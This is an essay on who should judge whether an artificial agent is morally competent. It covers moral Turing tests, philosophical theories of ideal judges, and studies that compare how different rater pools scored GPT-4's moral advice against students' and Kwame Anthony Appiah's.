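# Who should judge whether an artificial agent is moral, and how the judges' groups shape the verdict

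## What is a social moral test, and what does its panel do?

Machine ethics, a field shared between computer science and philosophy, studies how to build machines that act in morally acceptable ways. It is hard to check whether such a machine works. An engineer can check a thermostat by watching whether the heating comes on at the set temperature, but nobody has a comparable measurement for morality. People disagree about what is right, and philosophers disagree about whether there are objective moral facts for a machine's answers to match.

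In a social moral test, human judges, rather than an answer key, decide whether an artificial agent is morally competent. They read what the machine says or watch what it does, then give a verdict. These judges form the panel and come from a rater pool, which might be paid online workers, students or clergy. Many such tests also need a comparator, a human whose answers are compared with the machine's. Somebody has to choose all of these people, and a different choice may give a different result.

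### Turing's jury

Most of these tests are modeled on the imitation game, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) to replace the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden computer and a hidden human and tries to work out which is which. The interrogator may ask anything. The computer may use any trick to mislead the interrogator, including a long pause before a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem, while the human tries to help the interrogator decide correctly. The machine passes if interrogators choose wrongly often enough.

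Turing wanted to avoid arguing about what "think" means. If common usage fixed the meaning, he wrote, the answer to whether machines can think would have to come from "a statistical survey such as a Gallup poll", which he thought absurd. His game still leaves the decision to people, but it gives them a question with a right answer, so they can be mistaken. The judge he had in mind was "an average interrogator", who, in the benchmark Warwick and Shah quote, would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes.

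Two years later, in *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, Turing and Braithwaite (1952) discussed the game on BBC radio with the mathematician Max Newman and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. A jury now replaced the lone interrogator. Each jury had to judge many times, and sometimes the contestant really was a man, so nobody could do well by answering "machine" every time. The machine would pass if it fooled a "considerable proportion" of the jury, which is a vague aggregation rule (a rule for turning many verdicts into one). Jurors could ask anything. Turing compared their questions to those in a law court, which often aren't really questions, as the philosopher Diane Proudfoot recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*.

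Turing also said that the jury's members should not be "experts about machines", a remark that Pantsar (2025), in *Intelligence is not deception*, takes from the work of the Turing scholar Jack Copeland. Copeland adds that they should not be experts about the human mind either. Pantsar, following the philosopher Susan Sterrett, notes that the usual form of the game is very sensitive to the interrogator's skill, so a programmer who knows a chatbot's typical slips will catch machines that fool everybody else. Rathi, Bergen and Jones, in *Judging the Judges*, describe the Turing test as an evaluation of the judge as well. By choosing a panel without specialists, Turing decided how much scrutiny a machine had to survive.

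### From thinking to morality

In 2000 the philosophers Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser applied the game to ethics in *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent*. In their moral Turing test, judges talk with the two hidden players only about morality. If the judges cannot pick out the machine more often than chance, it counts as a moral agent. The aim, in a passage that Stahl quotes in *Information, Ethics, and Computers* (2004), was to "bypass disagreements about ethical standards". A Kantian and a utilitarian who never agree on what makes an act right can still agree on whether a judge guessed correctly.

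A machine could fail the test by answering too well. If the human player gets irritable, favours his friends and forgets about bystanders, and the machine never does, a sharp judge will spot the machine at once. Turing saw the same weakness in his own game. He conceded that the odds might be too heavily against the machine, since a man pretending to be a computer would give himself away immediately by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic. Copeland concludes, in an introduction to the 1950 paper, that success in the game is arguably enough to show thinking but that failure does not show its absence. The weakness is more awkward in a moral test, because a builder who wants the machine to pass has a reason to give it human faults.

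In the comparative moral Turing test, Allen and his colleagues replaced the conversation with pairs of descriptions of morally significant actions, one by a human and one by a machine, without the details that would identify either. Judges say whether one agent is less moral than the other, instead of which one is the machine. The machine passes if they do not judge it less moral than the human.

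Asking judges which agent acted less morally fixes the problem of the machine that is too good, but it brings back the disagreements that the original test was supposed to bypass, this time among the judges. The organisers know which agent is the machine, but they have no known answer for which one acted less morally, so they can't check a judge's verdict on that. A Kantian and a utilitarian can mark the same pair in opposite ways, and the result depends on how many of each sit on the panel.

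### What a panel can be asked to do

Identifying whether a person or a machine wrote an answer and comparing the quality of answers call for different people. Someone who spends all day with chatbots would be very good at spotting the machine's answer but would have no special authority to say which of two answers is kinder.

A panel can also do its work before the machine has produced anything. Its members answer the test questions themselves, and the machine passes if its answers match theirs often enough, as in the Ethical Turing Test of Anderson and Anderson, where the panel consists of ethicists. The answer key is then only the panel's opinion, even though the test looks like an ordinary exam.

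This third job is more common than it may sound. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, surveyed 49 papers that describe machines with some explicit form of ethics. They found that a test of such a machine needs a "ground truth" to compare its output with, and that researchers take this from non-experts, from experts or from the law. They have doubts about all of these:

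- Ordinary people's morality varies between cultures and splits single countries down the middle, as abortion and euthanasia do in the United States. Agreement is no guarantee either, since broad majorities once accepted slavery.
- Experts in ethics are "sometimes deeply divided" on fundamental matters, and some researchers question whether they have any special expertise.
- The law does not cover most of everyday morality. Lying is legal in most contexts, but people would be outraged by a "moral" machine that deceived them constantly.

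Their survey predates the current generation of chatbots and covers systems that researchers built to be ethical, often out of logical rules, but the choice it describes remains. Anyone who scores a machine against "the correct answer" to a moral question has to get that answer from somewhere, usually from a group of people. More worryingly, more than half of the researchers it covers offered no evaluation of their system or only an informal one, such as a few worked examples.

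Tolmeijer and colleagues also give a reason not to overstate the importance of who judges. Most of daily life doesn't involve dilemmas like the trolley problem, and ordinary people and experts largely agree about what decent behaviour is. If a machine's duties are mundane enough, many different panels should reach the same verdict. The choice of judges matters in cases where they would disagree, and a test with only easy cases will not reveal those disagreements.

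### Performance and competence

Whatever the task, judges see only what the machine produces. They can use this to assess its moral performance, which is giving answers or acting in ways that they find morally acceptable. Moral competence is the further ability to reach such answers because of the morally relevant considerations. A morally competent machine would condemn a theft because of what the theft does to the victim, not because the word "theft" usually precedes the word "wrong".

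Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, both pioneers of computing, raised an objection to Turing's test in 1956. They pointed out that a conversation of fixed length can go in only finitely many ways, so somebody could in principle write them all down in a table, with a good reply to every possible remark. A computer that merely looked up its replies would pass, and presumably it would not be thinking. Copeland answers that no real computer could store or search such a table, and that Turing needed his test to work only in the actual world. That seems a fair defence against this one machine, but it doesn't rule out more practical ways of producing good answers for the wrong reasons. A moral test faces this problem even with people, since a well-read cynic can give excellent moral advice.

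Stahl made a stronger claim. He argued that moral judgement involves applying an abstract principle to a concrete situation, which requires understanding what the information means, and that this understanding depends on having a body and a place in the world. Computers in 2004 processed data without that understanding, so he expected them to have trouble with the moral Turing test. Later events could test this link between competence and performance. Once a machine does well before a panel, anyone who holds Stahl's view has to accept either that the machine has acquired the understanding or that the panel's verdict is no evidence of it.

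A separate objection, from Thomas and Hussain (2023) in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, is that both versions of Allen's test assess descriptions of actions or the ability to talk about morality, not the actions themselves. A person can correctly say that helping a stranger is good and never help one. The objection is strongest against tests made up of written opinions. It is weaker against the comparative version if the descriptions accurately record what the machine did, because the judges are then assessing its conduct indirectly.

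### GPT-4 before 286 judges

For more than twenty years, the moral Turing test was mainly a subject of philosophical debate. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) then ran modified forms of both the original and the comparative version in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*. As far as they knew, this was the first systematic trial of either. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4, a leading model at the time but now several generations old, so the experiment is out of date as a measure of what AI can do. It is still a very clear example of how such a test works, because the same judges did two different tasks with the same material.

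The researchers recruited US adults through Prolific, a paid-survey website, and matched the sample to the adult population by age, gender and ethnicity. Of the 363 people who agreed to participate, 299 finished, and 13 of those failed a check question, which left 286 judges. Each judge saw ten scenarios, five in which somebody did something seriously wrong, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint, and five in which somebody only broke a convention, such as by wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Below each scenario were two short explanations of why the act was or was not wrong, one by an undergraduate and one by GPT-4.

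In the first round, the judges did not know that a machine was involved. They answered ten questions about each pair, such as which author was more virtuous and which response they agreed with more, and could always say they had no preference. When the researchers then asked who had written the passages, only seven people suggested anything other than a human.

Scores for each quality could range from −10, if a judge always preferred GPT-4, to +10, if the judge always preferred the student. The median was −3 for intelligence, −2 for rationality and agreement, and −1 for trustworthiness, virtue, fairness and being the better person. Neither side had a significant lead on compassion, emotionality or bias. GPT-4 had to be rated no worse than the students, and it was rated better on most of the qualities.

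The machine's lead was small. The median of −1 for virtue means that, over ten pairs, the typical judge chose the machine as the more virtuous author only one more time than the student. The overall median was −1.4. Aharoni and colleagues report a large effect (r = −0.64), but this mostly reflects how many judges favored the machine rather than how strongly they favored it.

Before the second round, the researchers told the judges that a chatbot had written one response in each pair, and the judges went through the pairs again to identify it. Aharoni and colleagues had predicted that people would do no better than guess, but the typical judge got seven out of ten right, and 80 per cent of the judges were right more than half the time. GPT-4 therefore failed this moral test, although it had passed the first with the same judges and the same twenty passages. The share of correct answers ranged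 from 58 per cent, for a scenario about setting a fire, to 82 per cent, for one about trying on a shirt in a shop. Only the result for the fire scenario was not statistically significant after correction.

Aharoni and colleagues suspect that the judges could identify GPT-4 because its responses were better, which would be the failure that Allen and his colleagues had worried about. They call this only a possibility, and the judges may instead have noticed differences in length and wording. GPT-4's responses averaged 405 characters and the students' 324. When the researchers asked what had distinguished the two, 70 per cent of judges ticked length and 70 per cent ticked word choice.

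An exploratory result from the study also counts against the idea that judges recognised GPT-4 by the quality of its answers. They preferred GPT-4 more strongly in the scenarios about serious wrongs, but were slightly better at identifying it in the ones about conventions (73 per cent against 70). If they had been relying on quality, one would expect the reverse. The difference is too small to be conclusive, but style seems at least as likely an explanation. Longer and more polished prose may have helped GPT-4 in the first round too.

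Aharoni and colleagues do not infer competence from any of this. They point out that GPT-4 could tell a moral wrong from a breach of convention, but that criminal psychopaths can do this too.

### The other people in the test

The 286 judges in this experiment were representative of one country's population by age, gender and ethnicity. All were fluent in English, and most had little recent experience of talking to a language model. A panel matched to the same population by religion, for example, might have looked rather different.

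A machine passes the comparative test by being no worse than a human, so someone has to choose which humans to compare it with. In PsyPost's *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds*, Aharoni said the team wanted to compare the chatbot's commentary with that of a "typical, college-educated American", but the human answers came from 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course. The researchers suggest that using answers from graduate students or professors of philosophy would have made the judges' task harder. Those answers might also have eliminated GPT-4's lead.

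Two trained raters picked out the best of the students' answers before the judges saw any, to give the human side its strongest showing, while GPT-4's first response to each scenario was used without any selection. The raters looked for a minimum length, a direct answer to the question and at least one moral reason. They also scored each answer for its general quality and for how far they agreed with it. The human answers that reached the judges were therefore chosen partly because they matched the moral opinions of two other people, about whom the article gives almost no information. Raters with a different outlook could have chosen different answers to compare with GPT-4's.

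The people who write the questions also influence the verdict. The scenarios came from earlier research by Aharoni, which had sorted them into moral wrongs and breaches of convention. The breaches of convention include a man wearing a skirt to the office and someone eating with their fingers in a restaurant. In much of the world, eating with one's fingers breaks no rule, and some communities would consider the skirt a moral matter. The researchers acknowledge that the people who wrote the human responses came from a Western population, that GPT-4's training data may over-represent Western political views, and that the responses may not resemble what people elsewhere would say.

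Age, education, political ideology and experience with language models did not significantly predict how well a judge could identify the machine, a task with a right answer. Aharoni and colleagues report no such analysis for the quality ratings, where a judge has only their own moral outlook to go on.

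## Does a panel detect moral competence, or decide what counts as it?

Suppose the 286 judges who rated GPT-4's moral explanations above the students' had preferred the students' instead. They might have overlooked a skill GPT-4 had, or there might have been nothing to overlook, because being good at moral explanation is just impressing people like them. Which of these is true affects what a panel's verdict means and who should be on the panel.

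### An instrument or an electorate

On the detection view, whether an agent has moral competence doesn't depend on what anybody thinks. The panel is a measuring instrument and can be wrong, just as a smoke alarm can go off because of burnt toast or stay silent during a fire. The rival view, response-dependence, holds that having a property consists in producing certain responses in certain judges. If moral competence is response-dependent, a panel of the right people works more like an electorate. Its verdict settles whether the agent is competent, just as votes settle who becomes mayor, so the panel can't be mistaken even if its choice is foolish.

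An organiser who holds the detection view should choose reliable judges, who usually recognise competence when it is present and rarely see it when it is absent. An organiser who accepts response-dependence needs judges with standing, meaning people whose responses count. A person can have standing without being reliable, just as a voter who is a poor judge of character still has a vote.

Pantsar, writing about intelligence, distinguishes false positives, where people see intelligence in a system that has none, from false negatives, where they miss it. He thinks Turing was mainly worried about false negatives, at a time when Jefferson was warning people not to read mental qualities into machines. False positives are more of a concern for a moral test, since a machine that wrongly passes may end up advising people or making decisions about them. Pantsar would trust the experts in a field to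 evaluate intelligence in that field. That choice is based on reliability, but philosophers dispute whether ethics has such experts.

If a panel detects moral competence, a better method of detection can also replace it. Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, argue that such a test is not enough for an ethical evaluation of an autonomous system. They prefer verification, in which engineers make the system transparent by explicitly representing how it gets from norms to decisions. This proposal only makes sense on the detection view, because if competence consisted in the panel's response, nothing inside the machine could show that the panel was wrong. Verification is limited because a large language model comes with no explicit list of the norms it applies. Somebody also has to decide which norms a verified machine should follow, so judges must still be chosen, but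 at an earlier stage.

Aharoni and colleagues also treat their panel as an instrument for detecting moral competence. They write that, if we take Turing's legacy seriously, a machine whose output matches a human's is intelligent for all practical purposes, yet they see reason to doubt that current language models have moral intelligence. One can accept the panel's ratings and still doubt the models' competence only if the two are separate.

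### Response-dependence and colour

Colour is the standard example of a response-dependent property. A ripe tomato looks red to most people in daylight. Under an orange street lamp it looks brown, and some colour-blind people have trouble telling it from an unripe one in any light, but we still call the tomato red. Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, states the theory that something is red if and only if it looks red to normal subjects in normal conditions. Some versions say "ideal" instead of "normal".

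The formula allows for error. Someone who calls the tomato brown because of the street lamp or faulty eyesight is wrong. But if people with normal sight all see red in good light, they cannot all be wrong. Whether the tomato is red also depends on its skin, which reflects some wavelengths and absorbs others. Proudfoot makes the same point about intelligence in *Turing's Three Senses of 'Emotional'*, where she says that whether something is intelligent depends partly on the observer's reaction and partly on the thing's own qualities.

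Applied to moral competence instead of redness, the theory is that an agent is morally competent if and only if it appears so to normal judges in normal conditions. Almost everything then depends on what "normal" means. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023), which discusses the same formula for intelligence, describes choosing normal conditions as a typical problem for such theories and choosing a normal interrogator as another challenge. For colour, a sorting task can identify people with red-green colour blindness, because they confuse things that others can tell apart, and nobody has to settle first what colour anything really is. It is much less clear what the equivalent task for moral judges would be.

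### What Turing wrote in 1948

Scholars who see Turing's interrogators as an instrument disagree about what the interrogators measure. On the behaviourist reading, which Wheeler (2020) describes as routine in *Deceptive Appearances*, they measure the machine's behaviour. Proudfoot (2024), in *The Turing Test*, summarises this position as the view that there is nothing more to thinking than behaving as if you think. On the inductive reading, success in the game is evidence about the processes inside the machine.

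Proudfoot rejects both and argues that Turing held a response-dependence view. Her main evidence is *Intelligent Machinery*, Turing's 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. Its last section, "Intelligence as an emotional concept", contains the earliest version of the imitation game. A rather poor chess player plays against either another poor player or a "paper machine", a person who works out each move by following written rules. Turing had tried something like this himself, and wrote that the player may find it quite difficult to tell which opponent he has.

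Proudfoot derives a criterion from this report and the later versions of the game: a computer is intelligent if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator, in the actual world and in a game with no restriction on topics. Appearing intelligent in this way is sufficient but not necessary, because Turing accepted that an intelligent machine might fail. The phrase "in the actual world" rules out a machine that relies on a table of ready-made replies, because the table would be impossibly large.

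Proudfoot argues that if the interrogators are only a means of measuring the machine, they are a bad one, because an interrogator may be gullible or a programmer lucky. It would be simpler to set the machine some tasks and leave out the deception and the human contestant. She also denies that Turing was looking for evidence about inner processes. In the 1952 broadcast, Newman said that, as he understood the test, nobody could go behind the scenes and criticise the machine's method, and Turing agreed. Turing also said that once people see cause and effect working themselves out in the brain, they regard it as "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work" rather than thinking.

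The 1948 report supports her less firmly than one might expect. Turing wrote that the extent to which "we regard something as behaving in an intelligent manner" depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the object's properties. Taken literally, this is a claim about when people attribute intelligence to a thing, not about when the thing has it. Someone who holds the detection view could agree, because any detector's output depends partly on its own condition, as a smoke alarm's does on its battery. In Turing's example, one man considers an object intelligent and another does not, because the second has found out the rules of its behaviour. The detection view can accommodate this too, since Turing did not say that either man was right.

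The section's title and a remark elsewhere in Turing's report that the idea of intelligence is "emotional rather than mathematical" support Proudfoot's reading better, because both concern the concept itself. But it isn't obvious what Turing meant by "emotional", and Proudfoot's *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* (2022) answers two rival interpretations. Peter Millican takes the section to be about overcoming prejudice, and Bernardo Gonçalves takes Turing to be guarding against the bias of people who were sure that machines could never think. Proudfoot replies that Turing also used the word for objections he considered irrational and for the pain and pleasure signals in a learning machine, so the word alone cannot show that he thought all judgements of intelligence were biased. That seems right, but for the same reason the word alone cannot show that he thought intelligence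 was response-dependent. The report establishes that, for Turing, attributions of intelligence depend on the observer, but the claim that he thought intelligence itself does too is an inference, mostly from the design of the game.

Shlomo Danziger goes further than Proudfoot in taking Turing to mean that a machine is intelligent if society sees it as intelligent. Proudfoot objects that Turing often mocked the public's attitudes to machines and rejected the idea of settling the matter by Gallup poll. On her reading, only the verdicts of certain judges in certain conditions count, and the conditions are meant to remove bias. The game hides the machine so that its looks can't count against it. Interrogators are also wary of taking a machine for a human, because the mistake would embarrass them. The result also depends on a full jury, as *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) stresses, so one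 person's quirks can't decide it. However, a jury doesn't correct for quirks that all its members share.

Not all of this carries over to morality. Organisers can still hide the machine, but nobody can show a judge that she was mistaken to prefer its moral answer, so she needn't fear embarrassment. The man who found out the rules is also a poor model for a moral judge. Turing thought people have little temptation to see intelligence in behaviour they can explain and predict. But if you can predict that a friend will hand in a lost wallet, and explain why, she doesn't seem any less honest. If anything, people want a morally competent agent to be predictable in this way.

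### Bohn and Proudfoot on the moral Turing test

*The Moral Turing Test* (Bohn, 2024) defends a behavioural test as a good "sufficiency test" of whether an artificial intelligence can act morally. Passing would be enough to show that a machine acts morally, but failing would leave the question open. Proudfoot replied in the same journal with *Turing's Test vs the Moral Turing Test* (2024), and Bohn responded with *In Defense of the Moral Turing Test* (2025).

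Bohn's test is behavioural, and Proudfoot has argued since 2013 that Turing's was not. Her encyclopedia entry *The Turing Test* puts tests of moral agency among those that copy only part of Turing's format. If she is right about Turing, a defender of the moral version needs reasons other than Turing's.

Her earlier objection about gullible interrogators applies to any behavioural test with a human panel. Judges may approve of a machine's conduct because it was good or because they are easy to please, and in the second case their approval isn't enough to show moral competence. A defender of the test can answer that it needs harder questions and better judges, and that people have little except behaviour to go on when they judge one another. That is a reasonable answer, but it makes a pass strong evidence rather than a guarantee. It also means that someone has to establish which judges are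 better.

Proudfoot asks why a behaviourist would include deception and a human contestant in the imitation game when a series of tasks would be enough. This objection is weaker against a test of morality. The tester can agree and drop the deception, as Allen and his colleagues did in the comparative version, which uses the human to set the standard.

Bohn's question doesn't specify what a pass would be sufficient for. Acting morally could mean just doing the right thing, in which case a shopkeeper who gives the correct change only because he is afraid of getting caught would qualify. Watching behaviour is a good way to check for that. If acting morally also means acting for the right reasons, the shopkeeper doesn't qualify, and a panel that sees him only at the till won't find out why he does it.

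Moral competence, unlike moral performance, involves reasons, so the two views can be combined. Which considerations are morally relevant might depend on the responses of suitable judges, but whether a machine reached its answer because of those considerations is a fact about the machine that the judges' approval can't change. Even someone who accepts response-dependence about morality should therefore treat the panel as a way of detecting why the machine answered as it did, and a panel that sees only the answers probably isn't very good at this.

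### Hume's critics, Firth's observer and Rawls's judges

Whichever view an organiser takes, she needs a way to choose the right judges. The best-known answers come from the philosophers David Hume, Roderick Firth and John Rawls, who each listed the qualities a good judge should have. To use one of these lists, the organiser must be able to tell who satisfies it without already knowing the moral answers, because otherwise she is just choosing people who agree with her.

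Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* is mainly about art. He thought that beauty belongs to the observer's sentiment and not to the object, and he himself compared it to colour, saying that an object's true colour is the one it appears to have in daylight to a healthy eye. The standard of taste is the joint verdict of true judges, who have good sense, a delicate sensibility, practice in the art, experience of comparing works, and freedom from prejudice.

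Hume admitted that it is embarrassing to be asked where such critics are and how to distinguish them from pretenders. He replied that these are questions of fact, which people can argue about like any others. This is plausible for some of the qualifications. One can find out how many poems a person has read, for example. Hume illustrates delicacy, the ability to notice small ingredients, with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a large cask. One says it is good apart from a slight taste of leather, the other says the same but tastes iron, and everyone laughs at them. When the cask is empty, there is an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

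The organiser of a moral test could create her own answer key by giving the judges two nearly identical conversations, in one of which the machine leaves out a risk to a third person, and seeing who notices. This would check the judges' perception without asking them how much the omission matters, so it comes close to the sorting task for colour. The test would still depend on the organiser's moral belief that risks to third persons are worth noticing.

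Freedom from prejudice is harder to check. Hume wants the critic to think of himself as "a man in general" and forget his own circumstances. But to call someone's leaning a prejudice rather than a sound conviction, one has to decide whether it is justified. Critics can also miss their own prejudices, as Hume apparently did when he wrote that the coarsest painting would fill "a peasant or Indian" with admiration and called the Koran a "wild and absurd performance".

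Hume also stops relying on the critics' verdict when he turns from art to morality. He considers some differences in taste blameless. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and no standard can settle which preference is correct. But he makes no such allowance for the inhumanity of Homer's heroes, because he thinks a man who is confident of his moral standard will not change his feelings to suit any writer. Here the moral standard comes before the critics' verdict and determines which of their disagreements are acceptable.

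Firth's answer was to remove the human limits. In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), he proposed that calling an act right means, roughly, that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. An ideal observer knows all the non-moral facts and is "omnipercipient", meaning able to imagine every one of them vividly. The observer is also disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise a normal person. Firth limited the omniscience to non-moral facts to avoid circularity, as an online summary from EPFL, a Swiss technical university, explains. An observer defined as knowing the moral facts would not help us work out what they are.

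Firth's list therefore doesn't require any moral answers, but nobody satisfies it. Ordinary people can't easily work out what such an observer would feel either, and the philosopher Geoffrey Sayre-McCord objects that this point of view is too inaccessible. An organiser might approximate the observer by giving her judges more facts and excluding anyone with a stake in the result. That is sensible, but the theory doesn't guarantee that people who know half the facts will judge better than people who know a quarter.

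Rawls, who later became famous for *A Theory of Justice*, described judges whom one could actually find. According to his *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), a competent moral judge:

- is normally intelligent, but need not be brilliant;
- knows what one can reasonably expect an average intelligent person to know about the world and the consequences of common actions, and also knows the particular facts of the case;
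- is reasonable, which includes following the evidence, looking for reasons for and against, keeping an open mind and trying to allow for one's own biases;
- has a sympathetic knowledge of the human interests that are in conflict.

Rawls wanted only the judgements that such people make with confidence, after careful inquiry and with nothing to gain or lose. To qualify people as judges, he chose traits that help them to come to know things in general, and left out race, class and particular moral opinions. He is closer to the detection view than Firth is, because he uses their judgements as evidence for working out moral principles.

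An organiser could check much of Rawls's list by giving people an intelligence test and a quiz on the facts of the case, and observing how they respond to new evidence. But Alican (2017), in *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics*, finds the outcome more doctrinaire than a method designed for objectivity should have allowed. The weakest point seems to be the requirement of sympathetic knowledge. To check whether a judge understands the interests at stake, the organiser has to know whose interests those are, and people who disagree about abortion or eating meat often disagree about that.

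### A panel that accepts slavery

If nobody can say who the right judges are, one option is to let each group judge by its own standards. On this relativist view, an agent can be morally competent only relative to a particular group. Response-dependence leads to relativism if "normal judges" means whoever is normal in the society that runs the test.

Suppose a chatbot tells a man who has escaped from slavery how to reach safety, and a second chatbot tells his owner where to find him. A panel from a society that accepts slavery reads both conversations. The judges condemn the first chatbot for helping with a theft and praise the second for respecting property. According to the relativist, the second chatbot is the morally competent one relative to that society, and the panel has made no mistake. On this view, an abolitionist living there who defended the first chatbot would be wrong by definition,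 at least until enough of her neighbours agreed with her.

On the detection view, a panel of slaveholders is an unreliable judge of moral competence. Slaveholders could say the same about a panel of abolitionists, but people have better reason to believe that slavery is wrong than to believe that any particular panel is reliable. They can therefore check a panel against the wrongness of slavery, and against a few other moral judgments that are as well supported, even if the test has no answer key.

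Relativism also makes it hard to say what the two panels disagree about. If each means "competent by our standards", a slaveholder who calls the first machine incompetent and an abolitionist who calls it competent can both be right, just as one person can truthfully say "I'm hungry" and another "I'm not". *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) says that theories that tie the truth of moral statements to someone's mental state commonly face this difficulty, but argues that Firth's theory avoids it. Firth's standard is the same for everybody, so the slaveholder and the abolitionist make conflicting claims about how any ideal observer would react, and they can't both be right. Response-dependence therefore leads to relativism only if each group supplies its own judges.

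The relativist's best reply is that the panel fails by its own society's standards. Defenders of slavery relied on falsehoods about the people they enslaved, and the panel excluded those people even though they were part of the society. If competence is relative to what the whole group would think once it knew the facts, reasoned consistently and heard from everyone, the second machine probably fails in most real slaveholding societies. The relativist can add that her view doesn't require her to be neutral. She judges by her own group's standards, as she thinks everyone does, and by those standards slavery is an atrocity wherever it happens.

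This frees the relativist from having to admire the second machine, but her improved panel looks a good deal like Rawls's, and its demand to hear from enslaved people is itself a moral demand, which many slaveholders would have rejected. She must also account for the slaveholder who knows the facts, reasons consistently, has listened to the people he enslaves and still does not care. She has to say that the second machine is competent relative to people like him, and that he isn't wrong about anything further. Her opponents can't argue him out of his position either, as she may point out, but a person can be wrong even if nobody can persuade him of it.

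Relativism is much more plausible for the differences that Hume called blameless. Panels from two countries might disagree about whether a chatbot should have objected to someone eating with their fingers in a restaurant, and it seems fair to say that its advice was good in one country and bad in the other. But someone has to decide whether a disagreement is more like the one about table manners or the one about slavery, and that is also a moral judgement.

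## How much does the verdict change when the judges change?

Slaveholders and abolitionists would disagree about a chatbot that helps enslaved people escape. Researchers instead recruit paid online workers, students and occasionally professors, and it is much less obvious that these groups would disagree about a chatbot's advice.

### One columnist, one chatbot, three pools

Terwiesch and Meincke (2023), in *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, showed the same advice to three groups of raters. They took 20 letters from The Ethicist, a New York Times column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' dilemmas, including one from a man who had never told his spouse about a trust fund that paid him $25,000 a month. GPT-4 also answered each letter. The researchers gave it one of Appiah's replies as a sample of his style and adjusted their instructions until its answers were about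 as long as his (323 words on average against 343). This comparison is cleaner than that of Aharoni and colleagues, in which GPT-4 wrote more than the students did, and Appiah sets a much higher standard than an undergraduate.

The judges were 100 workers from Prolific, a group of MBA students at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, and 18 experts (13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi). Some judges saw one answer at a time and scored its usefulness from 1 to 7. Others saw both answers to a letter and chose the more useful one. The researchers did not tell the judges who wrote each answer.

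| Pool | Choices for GPT-4 | Share | Mean score, Appiah | Mean score, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 311 of 517 | 60.2% | 5.05 | 5.06 |
| MBA students | 135 of 263 | 51.3% | 4.27 | 4.21 |
| Academics and clergy | 61 of 110 | 55.5% | 4.94 | 4.92 |

If usefulness is a fair stand-in for moral quality, GPT-4 passed a comparative moral Turing test with every pool of judges. No pool scored GPT-4 or Appiah significantly above the other, and none chose Appiah more often than GPT-4.

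The students scored both authors about 0.8 points lower than the workers did, mainly because of a few dilemmas. This doesn't affect a comparison, because a panel that is equally strict with both sides still ranks them the same way, but it would affect a test with a fixed pass mark. If the required average were 4.5, GPT-4 and Appiah would both pass with the workers and the experts but fail with the students. Using a comparator therefore protects a test against one difference between panels, how strict they are overall.

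### Do the three pools really differ?

Terwiesch and Meincke report that laypeople slightly favour the AI's advice, while MBA students and experts have no preference. The significance tests behind this compared each pool with an even split and not with the other pools, so they do not show that the pools judge differently. If two pools both chose the AI 60 per cent of the time, one in 500 choices and the other in 50, the result would be significant only for the larger pool.

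Comparing the proportions directly leads to a different conclusion. The workers and the experts differ by 4.7 percentage points, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance more than a third of the time if the pools were alike. The workers and the students differ by 8.8 points, which looks like a real difference (p ≈ 0.02 on a standard test).

However, that test treats the 780 choices as if they came from 780 different people. Each judge could work through about ten dilemmas, and somebody who likes GPT-4's manner will probably choose it repeatedly, so ten choices from one person tell us less about the pool than one choice from each of ten people. The problem is worst for the experts, because only 11 people made all 110 of their choices.

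That count comes from *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026), the journal version of the study. The paper reanalyses the data with statistical models that allow for differences between individual judges and between dilemmas. Its 95 per cent confidence intervals for how often a typical judge chooses GPT-4, converted from odds to percentages, are 53 to 67 per cent for workers, 43 to 60 per cent for students and 34 to 75 per cent for experts. A rough comparison of workers and students from these estimates gives p ≈ 0.11, so the apparent difference is no longer significant.

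The study has too few judges to show whether the pools agree. The experts' interval covers everything from a clear win for Appiah to a landslide for GPT-4. Terwiesch and Meincke had little basis for their view that a different expert panel would have reached much the same result. They had recruited the experts mainly through their own networks. The pools may also have been too similar for a good test, since the vast majority of the online workers had at least a four-year degree.

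A later experiment makes the gaps between pools seem even less important. Meincke and colleagues showed the same 20 dilemmas to 212 new Prolific workers, again without naming the authors, and the workers chose GPT-4 in 53.7 per cent of cases. This was about six points from the original Prolific workers' result, a larger gap than the one between those workers and the experts. Another 211 workers saw a truthful label above each answer stating its source, and they chose GPT-4 in 46.8 per cent of cases. Adding the label changed the result by almost as much as replacing workers with students had, and it turned a narrow majority for GPT-4 into a narrow majority for Appiah.

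### Nine hundred judges and the same columnist

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) also compared a language model with Appiah. The researchers asked 900 people in the United States to rate advice on 50 dilemmas. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, the judges rated advice from GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance. The Wharton workers had given GPT-4 and Appiah practically identical scores.

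The judges are an unlikely explanation, because both teams recruited ordinary people online. Much else differed:

- GPT-4o was the newer model.
- The Wharton team made its model imitate Appiah. GPT-4o used more moral and more positive language than he did, which could account for part of its lead, although text analysis suggested that it wasn't the only factor.
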